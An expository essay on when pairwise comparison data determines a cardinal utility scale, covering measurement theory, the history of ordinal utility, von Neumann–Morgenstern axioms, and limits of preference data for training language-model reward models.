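# When comparison data pins down a cardinal utility scale

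## What does it mean to call a utility scale cardinal?

In economics and decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each option a person might choose, with higher numbers for options the person prefers. Nobody observes these numbers directly. Observers usually have comparison data, such as a record that a shopper took the tea and left the coffee, or that a reader marked the first of two summaries as better. These records seldom include how much better the winner was. Anyone who builds a utility function from them has to ask which of its features the comparisons determine and which come only from the modeller's choice of numbers.

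Economists and statisticians call a feature *identified* if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. The order of the options is easier to identify than the utility gap, which is the difference between two options' utilities. On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers is meaningful. A cardinal scale also has meaningful ratios of gaps, though its zero and unit can still be chosen freely.

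Suppose a language model writes three responses to the same prompt, and a scoring method gives response A a 3, response B a 1 and response C a 0. The gap between A's and B's scores is twice the gap between B's and C's. Whether we can conclude that A is better than B by twice as much as B is better than C depends on which other scores would represent the same data equally well.

### Scale types and admissible transformations

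Temperature is the familiar example. To convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, one multiplies by 9/5 and adds 32. The two scales have different zero points and different degree sizes, and both are valid. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out, an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C, because zero Celsius is not an absence of temperature. In Fahrenheit the same objects are at 140 and 86 degrees, a ratio of about 1.6. Ratios of differences, however, are the same on both scales. A rise from 30 to 60 °C is three times a rise from 10 to 20 °C, and in Fahrenheit these rises are 54 and 18 degrees, which is also a ratio of three to one.

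An *admissible transformation* is a change to the numbers that leaves them representing the same data equally well. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, derive the idea by splitting measurement into two problems. The representation problem is to show that the observed relations among objects have the same structure as some familiar relation among numbers. With comparison data, the observed relation is "preferred to", the numerical relation is "greater than", and any function u works if u(x) > u(y) exactly when the person prefers x to y. The uniqueness problem is to determine how any two successful assignments are related. If u succeeds, so does every strictly increasing function of u, and any two successful assignments are increasing functions of each other. Suppes and Zinnes insist that the answer to the uniqueness problem is mathematical and does not depend on the experimenter's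 point of view.

The usual names for the types of scale come from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946). After a British committee had spent seven years without agreeing on whether human sensation can be measured, Stevens, a psychologist, proposed classifying scales by the transformations that leave them intact.

| Scale | Admissible transformations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | any one-to-one substitution | numbers on football shirts |
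| Ordinal | any strictly increasing function | hardness of minerals |
| Interval | x′ = ax + b, with a > 0 | Celsius and Fahrenheit |
| Ratio | x′ = ax, with a > 0 | length, weight |

Suppes and Zinnes add the absolute scale, which allows no change to its numbers. A count of people in a room is an example. They list cardinal utility among the interval scales, with temperature and calendar dates. The transformation x′ = ax + b with a > 0 is called a *positive affine transformation*. It multiplies every score by the same positive number and then adds the same constant.

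A positive affine transformation preserves ratios of gaps. The new gap between A and B is (a·u(A) + b) − (a·u(B) + b) = a·(u(A) − u(B)), so the constant b cancels within each gap, and the factor a cancels when one gap is divided by another. Conversely, let v be any other scoring with the same order in which the gap from A to B is twice the gap from B to C. Set a = v(B) − v(C) and b = v(C). Then v(C) = a·0 + b, v(B) = a·1 + b and v(A) = a·3 + b, so v is a positive affine transformation of the original scores. For three responses in a known order, a cardinal scale therefore adds exactly one number to an ordinal one, the ratio 2. For n options with distinct top and bottom scores, it adds n − 2 numbers, since choosing a zero and a unit fixes two of the n scores.

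Stevens ends with a practical test for an unfamiliar scale. If the scale still serves its purpose after you square or cube its values, it is not even an interval scale. For example, cubing scores of 3, 1 and 0 gives 27, 1 and 0. A developer who only wants to pick the best of the three responses can use either set, so for that purpose the scores are ordinal, however they were produced.

### Meaningful statements

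A statement about scores is *meaningful* if its truth does not change under any admissible transformation. Suppes (1959), in *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic*, uses the sun's mass as an example. The claim that it is greater than 10⁶ is neither true nor false until someone names a unit, but the claim that it is at least ten times the earth's mass is true in every unit. A meaningful statement can also be false. *Ratios and Meaningfulness in Measurement* quotes Roberts's (1985) claim to weigh more than the elephant in the zoo, which is meaningful because it is false on every scale of weight.

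Suppes gives a less obvious case. A psychologist has a test whose scores only rank people, and conjectures that dividing the score by age will rank them by intelligence. A subject aged 7 who scores 3 has a lower quotient (3/7) than a subject aged 12 who scores 7 (7/12). If we relabel the score of 3 as 6 and leave the 7 alone, the order of the test scores stays the same, but the younger subject now has the higher quotient (6/7). Because ordinal scores can be relabelled in this way, dividing them by age does not give a meaningful ranking.

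The table below applies the same test to the three responses. The third column multiplies the original scores by 10 and adds 50, which is a positive affine transformation. The last column applies an increasing function that sends 0 to 0, 1 to 2.5 and 3 to 3.

| Claim | Scores 3, 1, 0 | Scores 80, 60, 50 | Scores 3, 2.5, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better than B | true | true | true |
| B is the median response | true | true | true |
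| The gap A–B exceeds the gap B–C | true | true | false |
| The gap A–B is twice the gap B–C | true | true | false |
| The mean of A and C is above B | true | true | false |
| A has three times the score of B | true | false | false |
| A beats B by 2 points | true | false | false |

One transformation is enough to show that a claim fails, but a claim that holds in one column may still fail under other transformations. The first two claims hold under every increasing function because they concern only order, and the next three hold under every positive affine transformation by the algebra above. The last two fail even on a cardinal scale, because "three times the score" requires a zero that is more than a convention and "2 points" requires an agreed unit.

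The row about the mean matters most in practice, because people who compare systems usually average their scores. Stevens observed that a median keeps its place under any order-preserving change while a mean may not, so strictly speaking, means should not be computed on an ordinal scale. He declined to forbid the practice because it often leads to fruitful results. That is a reasonable defense of the practice in general, but it doesn't help decide whether a particular comparison of averages would have reversed under an equally good set of scores.

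The criterion also has a logical defect, which Suppes himself found. A valid argument can lead from meaningful premises to a meaningless conclusion. For example, the premise that only one object exists implies that if some object has a mass of 2, every object does. Changing the unit never affects the truth of the premise or of the logical truth that links it to the conclusion, but it can affect the truth of the conclusion in a world with two unequal masses. In response, Suppes explored a logic with "meaningless" as a third truth value. The defect affects chains of deduction more than single claims such as those in the table.

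### How utility differences left economics and came back

Nineteenth-century economists assumed more than an order. They derived consumer demand from assumptions such as diminishing marginal utility, the idea that each further unit of a good adds less utility than the one before, which is a claim about gaps in utility. Vilfredo Pareto argued in his *Manual* of 1909 that demand theory could do without such claims, and later writers, including John Hicks, had finished removing them by 1939. Hicks proposed to reject every concept that he could not derive from the indifference map, a ranking of baskets of goods in which some baskets may tie. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, point out that this restricted preference as well as utility. The theory no longer had a place for a sentence such as "she prefers chocolate to coffee more than she prefers tea to herbal tea",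 because it compares the strengths of two preferences instead of just ranking the drinks.

Pareto conceded in the *Manual* that a consumer may know whether moving from one basket to a second brings more satisfaction than moving from a third to a fourth, but he set such comparisons aside as too imprecise for science. In 1934 Oskar Lange took up this passage and claimed that a person who can compare these transitions has a cardinal utility function. His proof was unsound, but Franz Alt gave a valid one in 1936. Alt started from an ordering of pairs of options and stated axioms under which the ordering yields a utility function with the uniqueness that cardinality requires.

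Moscati, in *How Cardinal Utility Entered Economic Analysis during the Ordinal Revolution*, concludes from this debate that cardinal utility in the modern sense came out of the discussion that Pareto began, which was most intense between 1934 and 1938. Many popular histories wrongly place it before the ordinalists. Moscati (2013), in *How cardinal utility entered economic analysis*, notes that economists did not at first use the word "cardinal" for utility whose zero and unit can be chosen freely.

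In 1935, R. G. D. Allen replied to Lange with an objection that still has force. An observer can see which basket a consumer takes, but Allen wrote that choices offer no evidence about whether one increase in utility is larger than another, and that only introspection or asking people about their experience can support such an assumption.

### The three tenets of ordinalism

Baccelli and Mongin take the ordinalist position apart into three claims:

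1. A utility function does nothing more than express preferences in numbers.
2. To have preferences is only to be disposed to rank the options.
3. All that an observer can learn from someone's choices is that ranking.

The first two claims together imply that utility is ordinal. The first alone does not, and Baccelli and Mongin object to accounts that conflate the two. A utility function can be a pure representation, not a measure of pleasure or satisfaction, and still represent the strength of preferences, provided that preferences have strengths. The second claim implies the third, since choices cannot reveal a strength that does not exist. But someone can reject the second and keep the third. On Baccelli and Mongin's reading, Lange did so by holding that people can compare their own preference differences, but that an observer cannot learn about those comparisons from choices alone. The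 philosopher Patrick Suppes rejected both claims. He held that choices of a suitable kind are evidence about preference differences, and better evidence than introspection.

People who work with comparison data most need to settle the third claim. A rater may well feel that A is far better than B and B only slightly better than C. If the third claim is right, no number of "A over B" and "B over C" judgments will convey that difference in strength. Anyone who rejects the claim has to name a kind of choice that does convey it and state the assumptions under which it does.

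### Cardinal outright and cardinal within a form

Baccelli and Mongin call a utility function *absolutely cardinal* if it is unique up to a positive affine transformation, with no further condition, and *relatively cardinal* if it has that uniqueness only within a chosen format of representation. They introduce the distinction to clear up a post-war dispute over von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem on choices between gambles, where the format is expected utility, but the distinction applies much more widely.

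Suppose we have the most favourable data imaginable: a person directly reports, for any two pairs of options, which preference difference is larger, and the set of options is rich enough for these reports to fix the ratios of gaps. The natural format is subtraction, in which the person prefers w to x at least as strongly as y to z exactly when u(w) − u(x) ≥ u(y) − u(z). Within that format, u is unique up to a positive affine transformation. But if we replace every score by its exponential, v = exp(u), the same reports hold exactly when v(w)/v(x) ≥ v(y)/v(z). So v represents the same reports using division instead of subtraction, and it is not an affine transformation of u. In the running example, the scores 3, 1 and 0 become roughly 20.1, 2.7 and 1, so the gap from A to B goes from twice the gap from B to C to about ten times that gap. Both formats fit every report the person could give,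 so we cannot use the reports to choose between them.

Baccelli and Mongin hold that a relatively cardinal function can still represent preference differences, and they doubt that decision theory will ever produce an absolutely cardinal one, comparable to temperature measurement. Temperature itself may not be absolutely cardinal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ernst Mach noted that thermometric fluids expand at different rates that are not linearly related, and he held that equality between temperature intervals is undefined until someone chooses a standard fluid. A relatively cardinal scale still provides much more than an ordering, because fixing the format also fixes the ratio of any two utility differences. A claim that a utility scale is cardinal is therefore incomplete unless it names the format.

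### Reward models, link functions and noise

A *reward model* produces scores such as 3, 1 and 0. It is a neural network, usually adapted from a language model, that takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. To train one, developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt and have a rater, either a person or another model, mark the better response in each pair. They then adjust the network so that the marked responses tend to score higher. The usual method models the probability that the rater picks the first response as a function of the gap between the two scores, and adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The scores then serve as rewards for training the language model. It writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the language model towards responses that score higher, generally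 with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. This algorithm uses the numerical scores, even though the raters only chose between the responses in each pair.

The *link function* converts a utility gap into a choice probability. It is increasing, so a larger gap makes the higher-utility option more likely to be chosen, and in the standard cases a gap of zero gives a probability of one half. Reward models mostly use the logistic link, F(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), which gives the Bradley–Terry model. Under this link, A's lead of 2 over B means that the rater picks A about 88% of the time, and B's lead of 1 over C means that the rater picks B about 73% of the time. The exponential scores give the same probabilities when an option's score is divided by the pair's total. For A against B, 20.1/(20.1 + 2.7) is also about 0.88.

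A link function treats choice as partly random, since a rater who sees the same pair twice may answer differently. The *noise level* is the spread of that randomness, and the model divides the utility gap between A and B by it before applying the link. A rater with a gap of 4 and a noise level of 2 picks A as often as a rater with a gap of 2 and a noise level of 1. We cannot tell these two raters apart from comparisons of A with B alone, so a modeller who sets the noise level to 1, as the usual training objective does implicitly, is choosing the unit of the scale.

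## What do choices made without error reveal?

Suppose a rater always picks the option with the higher utility u. These choices determine only the order of the options, so they give an ordinal scale. To prove this, take any strictly increasing function g and give each option x the new score v(x) = g(u(x)). Then v(x) > v(y) exactly when u(x) > u(y), so u and v predict the same choices and the same ties. Conversely, suppose some scoring v predicts the same choices as u. Options with equal u-scores must then have equal v-scores, so v(x) = g(u(x)) for some function g, and g is strictly increasing because v ranks the options as u does.

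More comparisons do not help, because the proof already covers every pair. A set of n options has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and once the rater has compared them all, any further answer is a repeat. More options do not help either. If the rater places a fourth response D between A and B, D's score can be anything between theirs, and the scores of A and B can still change.

The proof assumes that some utility function exists. When the options form a finite or countable list, one exists if the rater can rank every pair and the ranking is transitive. To construct u, we list the options in any order and let u(x) be the sum of 1/2ᵏ over every position k whose option is worse than x. A better option beats the worse one and everything the worse one beats, so its sum is larger. The ratio of gaps between scores, however, depends on the order we chose for the list. If we list the three responses as A, B, C,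 their scores are 3/8, 1/8 and 0, and the gap from A to B is twice the gap from B to C. If we list them as C, B, A, the scores of A, B and C are 3/4, 1/2 and 0, and the gap from A to B is half the gap from B to C.

Larger sets need a further condition. Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that a complete and transitive preference has a continuous utility function if the preference is continuous and the set of options is connected and separable. Continuity means roughly that tiny changes to two options do not reverse a strict preference between them. A set is connected if it is in one piece, and separable if some countable collection of options comes arbitrarily close to every option. The set of all baskets of divisible goods is both connected and separable.

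If a person always takes the basket with more food and looks at clothing only to break ties, their preferences violate continuity and no utility function can represent them. Each amount of food would need its own interval of utilities, from the utility of that food with no clothing to its utility with one unit of clothing. These intervals could not overlap, and each would contain a rational number, but there are uncountably many amounts of food and only countably many rationals. Reward models do not face this problem because prompts and responses are finite strings of text, which form a countable set.

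### One model, many prompts

If a developer could choose a response to each prompt separately, they would only need to know the order of the responses, since they could give every prompt its top-ranked one. Utility gaps matter when a change that improves the answer to one prompt worsens the answer to another. A language model answers every prompt with the same network, so training often forces such trade-offs. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) followed 100 held-out examples through a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The average loss, which measures how badly the model fits the raters' choices, fell, but the loss on 27% of the examples was higher than at the start.

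They illustrate the problem with two models and three prompts. The first model removes a dangerous error from an answer to a medical question, an improvement worth 100 units of utility. The second has better spelling and style on the other two prompts, an improvement worth 0.2 units on each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, but the first is ahead by 99.6 units in total.

| Prompt | Better model | Gap in the example | Another gap that fits the same choices |
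|---|---|---|---|
| Medical question | safer | 100 | 0.1 |
| Second prompt | tidier | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Third prompt | tidier | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With the gaps in the last column, the tidier model is better by 0.3, but an error-free rater would still make the same three choices. A developer who counts wins instead in effect assumes that all three gaps are equal, and the choices don't support that assumption.

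### Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility theorem

Their Theorem 4.1 generalises the example. It rests on four premises:

1. A developer has preferences over whole models. A model assigns each of finitely many prompts a probability distribution over finitely many responses. The preferences are complete, transitive and continuous. They also satisfy independence: if the developer prefers one model to another, mixing both with a third model in the same proportion does not change that.
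2. Preferences about a single prompt follow from preferences about models. One response to a prompt is better than another if swapping it in would improve any model that is otherwise unchanged.
3. The data consist of any finite number of records. Each record contains a prompt, two responses to it and an error-free judgment of which is better.
4. A training algorithm sees only these records and a set of feasible models, meaning those that training can reach, and it returns one model from that set.

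The theorem is that no algorithm returns the most preferred feasible model for every feasible set and every preference of this kind. To prove it, suppose two feasible models differ on two prompts, with the first model better on prompt 1 and the second better on prompt 2. For one developer, the gap in utility is 2 on prompt 1 and 1 on prompt 2. For another, it is 1 on prompt 1 and 2 on prompt 2. Both developers mark the same responses as better, so their data are identical and the algorithm must return the same model to both. One of them therefore doesn't get the model they prefer.

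Whitfill and Slocum also show that the algorithm is missing a unit of utility shared across prompts. Under their axioms, a developer values a model by adding up its expected utility over the prompts. The utilities are unique up to multiplication by one positive number, the same for all prompts, and the addition of a constant that can differ from prompt to prompt. Their proof also shows more than the theorem claims. The second developer's utilities can be half the first's on prompt 1 and double the first's on prompt 2. The two developers then agree even on the ratios of utility gaps within each prompt, so the algorithm would still be unable to choose if it had a separate cardinal scale for every prompt.

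The preferences belong to a single developer, so the result does not depend on disagreement between people. It requires the third premise, which restricts each judgment to responses to one prompt. If the developer compared the two models on both prompts at once, that single ordinal judgment would settle the case. The paper's subtitle, which says that alignment needs cardinal feedback, is therefore a little too strong. Whitfill and Slocum answer that such a comparison is impractical, because a rater might need weeks to decide between two whole models. They instead asked raters how much they would pay for each improvement.

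### Prompts as voters

An algorithm that sometimes misses the best model might still come close to it. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) use methods from voting theory to find out how far short it can fall. They treat a pretrained language model as a collection S of skills, which they call circuits, and a router that chooses a skill for each prompt. Further training changes only the router. This picture is simplified, but they cite evidence for it, including findings that base models already show the reasoning behaviours that later training strengthens.

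In the analogy, each prompt is a voter, each skill is a candidate, and a prompt's ranking of the skills follows the utility of the responses they would produce. The router maps each prompt to one of a limited number of internal representations and picks one skill for each representation. Prompts with the same representation therefore get the same skill, just as voters in the same district get the same winner.

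Their worked example has one district, three prompts and three skills. The utilities below fit it.

| Skill | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total utility | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Z | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 3 |

The Borda count gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks below it. X wins with 4 points, although Z has the highest total utility. Z is not the best skill for any prompt, but it is good for all of them. Voting theorists call such an option a compromise candidate.

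Borda's rule is relevant because the usual way of training reward models amounts to it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a logistic model with unlimited comparisons, where each response's score can be set independently. At the best fit, each response's predicted win rate, averaged over its rivals, equals its actual average win rate. The predicted rate rises with the response's score, so responses with higher actual win rates get higher scores, and the average win rate is the Borda score rescaled. In the example, X beats Z, X beats Y and Z beats Y, each on two prompts out of three. The best-fit scores are about 0.47 for X, 0 for Z and −0.47 for Y. Any utilities that produce the same three rankings give the same scores.

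Using another voting rule would not help the developer. If Z's utility were 0.1 on every prompt, the rankings would be the same, but X would be the best skill by a wide margin. Any rule that uses only the rankings must give the same answer in both cases.

### How much utility rankings can lose

Voting theorists measure this kind of failure by the ratio of the highest total utility among the available options to the total utility of the option the rule selects. The rule's *distortion* is the largest value of this ratio over all utilities consistent with the rankings. A distortion of 1 means that the rule always selects an option with the highest total utility. In the table, Borda's choice gives a ratio of 2.4/2 = 1.2, so Borda's distortion is at least 1.2.

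Theorem 3.3 of Zhao and colleagues gives a lower bound on distortion, the ratio of the best reachable model's average utility to the trained model's. For any pretrained model and any algorithm that trains it on error-free comparisons, some utility function makes this ratio at least on the order of √|S|, where |S| is the number of skills, even with unlimited data covering every prompt and every pair of skills. The bound requires far more prompts than skills or representations, and a similarly limited number of ways to sort prompts into representations. It holds even if utilities are never negative and each prompt's utilities sum to 1.

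The proof is easiest to follow with numbers. Suppose there are 100 skills.

1. Divide the prompts into ten groups in such a way that every representation receives nearly equal shares of all ten, however the router sorts the prompts. A random division does this with positive probability when prompts are plentiful enough, so at least one such division exists.
2. Let each prompt in group 1 rank skill 1 first, each prompt in group 2 rank skill 2 first, and so on, with the remaining skills in numerical order. The algorithm sees these rankings and returns a trained model.
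3. For each representation, the trained model chooses among the skills with certain probabilities. At least one of skills 1 to 10 has a probability of 1/10 or less. Call it the neglected skill.
4. Now choose the utilities. If a prompt ranks its representation's neglected skill first, let that skill be worth almost 1 to it and every other skill almost nothing. For all other prompts, let every skill be worth about 1/100. Tiny adjustments keep the rankings as they were in step 2.

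For about a tenth of the prompts, almost all the utility now depends on a correct response, which the trained model gives at most a tenth of the time. Its average utility is therefore at most about 1/10 × 1/10 + 9/10 × 1/100 = 0.019. A model that used the neglected skills would average more than 0.1, over five times as much. With |S| skills and √|S| groups, the same calculation gives a ratio of roughly √|S|/2. Step 4 of the published proof has a small error, because its adjustments rank skill 1 first for most prompts regardless of group. Giving each prompt's own favourite a slightly larger bonus fixes this.

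The factor √|S| describes a ratio of total utilities, which is not meaningful on a cardinal scale unless the zero is fixed. If we add 1 to every utility in the 100-skill example, the ratio drops from over 5 to about 1.1, although no preference has changed. Zhao and colleagues do fix a zero, and their convention that each prompt's utilities sum to 1 also ties together the units of different prompts. In their theorem, the algorithm lacks information about how utility is spread over the skills within each prompt. In Whitfill and Slocum's proof, the algorithm could have that information and still fail because it lacks a common unit.

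### Adding a few numerical judgments

A small amount of cardinal data removes most of the loss. Theorem 3.5 of Zhao and colleagues restates a result from *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2019), which studies elections where the organiser knows every voter's ranking and can also ask for some of the utilities behind it. For ordinary elections with m candidates and utilities that sum to 1, the 2019 paper reports that rankings alone leave a distortion of order m² under a deterministic rule and at least order √m under a randomised one. Asking every voter for only their favourite's utility reduces the deterministic figure to order m.

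Their better method, Acceptable Range Voting, begins with the same question. It then sets k thresholds, which are increasingly small fractions of the favourite's utility, and uses binary search on each ranking to find the last candidate whose utility is above each threshold. Each search takes about log m questions. The method then rounds each candidate's utility down to the nearest threshold, counts anything below the lowest threshold as zero, and elects the candidate with the largest rounded total. The distortion is at most 2m^(1/(k+1)). With k = log₂ m thresholds, this is less than 4 for any number of candidates, and the number of questions is of order log² m.

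With 1,000 candidates, that means asking each voter about 100 questions instead of 1,000. If each answer is only accurate to within a constant factor, the distortion is still bounded, but by a larger constant.

The log² figure counts questions per voter, which in the analogy means per prompt, so the total grows with the number of prompts. Readers can easily miss this when Zhao and colleagues write of "only" log²|S| queries. Amanatidis and colleagues prove their bound for a single election, while a language model has many districts and can redraw them. The bound extends to that case because the proof shows that the best possible total is at most a constant times the winner's rounded total. We can therefore apply it to each district separately and then choose the router with the largest rounded total overall.

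A more serious limitation is that the numerical remedy relies on the assumption that all voters use the same unit, so that a utility of 5 means the same thing from each of them. Amanatidis and colleagues also consider an easier kind of question, whether one option is at least d times as good as another. They need about as many of these questions to bound the distortion, but only if each voter's utilities sum to 1. They point out that without some such convention, these answers cannot even approximate a voter's actual utility.

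### When the theorems apply

Both impossibility results are worst-case. Whitfill and Slocum show that every algorithm fails for some preference, and Zhao and colleagues choose the utilities after the algorithm's choice is fixed. The theorems rule out a guarantee based on rankings alone, but they don't establish how often a developer's actual goals resemble these worst cases, or how much utility is lost by relying on comparisons for a typical collection of prompts.

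The loss also disappears if the model can treat each prompt separately. In the full version of Theorem 3.3, the bound is the smaller of √|S| and a second quantity that depends on the number of prompts per representation. If there are as many representations as prompts, the second quantity is below 1 and the bound is vacuous. A real language model takes the whole prompt as input, so it can distinguish two prompts, but whether it can identify in advance which skill each one needs is an open question.

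Zhao and colleagues studied *backtracking*, in which a model stops partway through a solution to recheck or revise its work, in the answers of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The great majority of the backtracking served no purpose, which suggests that R1 had learned to backtrack as a general habit and could not detect when it was needed. The evidence is thin because it comes from ten questions, and another language model classified the instances with only light checking by people.

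Another premise is that utilities come in fine gradations. If every response is either a success or a failure, and raters declare a tie when two responses have the same status, then a strict preference shows that one response succeeded and the other failed. The difference in utility is then the same for every strict preference. Zhao and colleagues therefore suggest telling raters to declare a tie unless one response is much better, though they expect this to work for only a narrow set of problems.

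Finally, the labels must carry no information about strength of preference. Noisy choices might carry some, since a rater may waver more when two options are close. Halpern and colleagues report a bound by Gölz and colleagues for raters who disagree with one another and choose according to the logistic model, with utilities between 0 and 1. If the noise level is 1/η, standard reward learning without a penalty for drifting from the original model has distortion at most of order η², however many responses there are. This bound becomes useless as the noise level approaches zero. Zhao and colleagues doubt that noise is informative in practice, particularly about reasoning, and they prove a companion theorem showing that the loss remains large under one kind of noisy choice.

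### Do raters penalise backtracking?

Zhao and colleagues argue that backtracking is a compromise candidate in real training data. For example, a direct strategy might solve seven of ten problems, with a utility of 1 each, while a backtracking strategy solves all ten, with a utility of 0.9 each because its answers are longer. Raters who compare the answers would prefer the direct strategy on seven problems and backtracking on three, even though the total utility is 7 for the direct strategy and 9 for backtracking.

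To test whether raters prefer direct answers, they took 50 questions from each of two benchmarks, MATH and LiveBench, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash write ten responses to each question. When a question had correct responses both with and without backtracking, they paired one of each. Another language model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, judged the pairs in place of human annotators, using either standard labelling instructions or a brief request to pick the better response. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which it preferred the direct answer, followed by the percentage in which it preferred the backtracking one.

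| Pair | Instructions | LiveBench | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest direct, longest backtracking | standard | 52 / 41 | 78 / 22 |
| Shortest direct, longest backtracking | brief | 70 / 30 | 94 / 6 |
| Shortest direct, shortest backtracking | standard | 56 / 44 | 72 / 28 |
| Shortest direct, shortest backtracking | brief | 70 / 30 | 78 / 22 |

The direct answer was ahead in every row, including those that reduce the difference in length. But the samples were probably small. All the percentages are consistent with 27 pairs for LiveBench and 18 for MATH, and with 27 pairs a split of 52% to 41% is a difference of three judgments. Human annotators might also judge differently from a language model from early 2025.

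The experiment's design matters more than its sample size. Both answers in each pair were correct, so a judge who preferred the shorter one may have been right about that pair. The selection also removed every question that backtracking got right and the direct approach got wrong, and those questions would give backtracking its higher total utility. The experiment thus supports one half of the argument, that backtracking tends to lose when both strategies succeed. Zhao and colleagues did not train a model on these labels, so they did not measure how much such training would reduce a model's ability. A developer who already knows that backtracking is valuable can tell raters to reward it, but cannot do this for useful strategies that nobody has identified yet.

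## Do choices between gambles fix a cardinal scale?

A gamble, or lottery, gives each of several outcomes with a stated probability. If a person who never makes errors compares gambles as well as sure outcomes, the comparisons still produce only a ranking. But the ranking now covers far more items, and it can fix the ratios of the utility gaps between the outcomes. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the proof in 1947, in an appendix to the second edition of their book on game theory. It rests on four axioms, which Demski states on the Alignment Forum in roughly these terms:

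1. Completeness: given any two gambles, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
2. Transitivity: if L is at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
3. Continuity: if M lies between L and N in the ranking, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
4. Independence: L is at least as good as M exactly when a chance p of L, and otherwise N, is at least as good as the same chance of M, and otherwise N. This holds for every gamble N and every p above zero.

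A sure outcome counts as a gamble with probability 1, and a gamble whose prizes are gambles counts as one gamble with the probabilities multiplied out. The proof relies mostly on independence, which requires that someone who prefers summary A to summary B also prefer "A on heads, C on tails" to "B on heads, C on tails", because the two gambles differ only if the coin lands heads.

### Building the scale

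Suppose again that there are three responses, A, B and C, with A the best and C the worst, and that u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. A person chooses between B for sure and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. The gamble is better than B at p = 1 and worse at p = 0, so by continuity some probability in between makes the two equally good. Only one probability does this, because independence makes every increase in the chance of A an improvement. If the person is indifferent at p = 0.7, then u(B) = 0.7.

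The gap from B to C is now 0.7 and the gap from A to B is 0.3. Under the earlier scores of 3, 1 and 0, the person would have been indifferent at a probability of one third.

We can use the same question to assign a number to any other response. Suppose D is as good as a 0.4 chance of A, so u(D) = 0.4. We can now predict, without asking, whether the person prefers D or an even chance of B or C. By independence, we can replace B in that gamble with the equally good 0.7 chance of A. The gamble then gives A with probability 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 and C otherwise. This is worse than a 0.4 chance of A, so the person prefers D.

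Every gamble reduces in this way to a gamble between A and C. If the original gamble gives outcome xᵢ with probability pᵢ, the reduced gamble gives A with probability Σ pᵢu(xᵢ), which is the original gamble's expected utility. The person prefers a higher chance of A, so they rank gambles by expected utility.

To prove uniqueness, suppose the expected value of another function v also ranks all gambles correctly. Each outcome x is as good as a gamble with chance u(x) of A and C otherwise, so v(x) = u(x)·v(A) + (1 − u(x))·v(C). Rearranging gives v(x) = [v(A) − v(C)]·u(x) + v(C). The bracket is positive because A is better than C, so v is a positive affine transformation of u. Conversely, if v = au + b with a > 0, the expected value of v is a times the expected value of u, plus b, because the probabilities sum to 1, so the two functions rank all gambles the same way.

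### The square of expected utility

The uniqueness proof assumes that v also scores gambles by averaging. Without that assumption, many other scores fit the same choices. Baccelli and Mongin give the example of the square of expected utility, which fits them if expected utility is never negative.

| Option | Expected utility | Its square |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| 0.7 chance of A, otherwise C | 0.7 | 0.49 |
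| D | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Even chance of B or C | 0.35 | 0.1225 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

Both columns rank the options in the same order, with the same tie, and would do so for any other gamble. But the gap from B to C is more than twice the gap from A to B in the middle column and slightly smaller than it in the last one. Someone who uses the squared scores can no longer calculate a gamble's score by averaging the scores of its prizes. The squared scores of A and C, weighted by 0.7 and 0.3, average 0.7, while the gamble's squared score is 0.49. To calculate that score from the prizes' squared scores, one would have to take their square roots, average them with the same weights and square the result.

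Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is thus cardinal only within the expected-utility format. William Baumol emphasized this in a 1958 article, and Econlib quotes his conclusion that, in the neoclassical economist's sense, the index is "just an ordinal measure". His conclusion is right about the ranking of gambles, which any increasing function of expected utility represents, but misleading about u itself.

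### Risk attitude or strength of preference?

A choice between two even-chance gambles shows which of two gaps in utility is larger. If a person prefers an even chance of w or z to an even chance of x or y, then ½u(w) + ½u(z) > ½u(x) + ½u(y), so u(w) − u(x) > u(y) − u(z). In the example, the person prefers B to an even chance of A or C because 0.7 exceeds 0.5, so the gap from B to C is larger than the gap from A to B. Many economists in the post-war debate took this to mean that such a person prefers B to C more strongly than they prefer A to B.

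Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa rejected that inference in 1957, and Baccelli and Mongin agree with them. The axioms concern preferences between gambles, not the strength of those preferences. A utility function derived from them can therefore describe a person's attitude to risk, but rearranging an inequality does not make it a measure of strength of preference as well. In 1954, Daniel Ellsberg had already distinguished the older notion of measurable utility from the newer one.

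Suppose one rater feels that B is exactly halfway between C and A, but dislikes risk and won't give up B for a gamble between A and C unless the chance of A is at least 0.7. Another rater doesn't dislike risk and feels that B is 70% of the way from C to A. If both satisfy the axioms, both have u(B) = 0.7 and make the same choice between any two gambles over the three responses, so we can't tell from those choices which rater is which.

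Reading strength of preference from the scale requires the premise that a person prefers an even chance of w or z to an even chance of x or y exactly when they prefer w to x more strongly than y to z. Only the second rater satisfies this premise. Baccelli and Mongin note that other theorists have written such a premise as formal axioms, which leaves open whether the axioms are plausible or only convenient. Testing them requires evidence about strength of preference that does not come from gambles, such as direct judgments of the gaps between outcomes.

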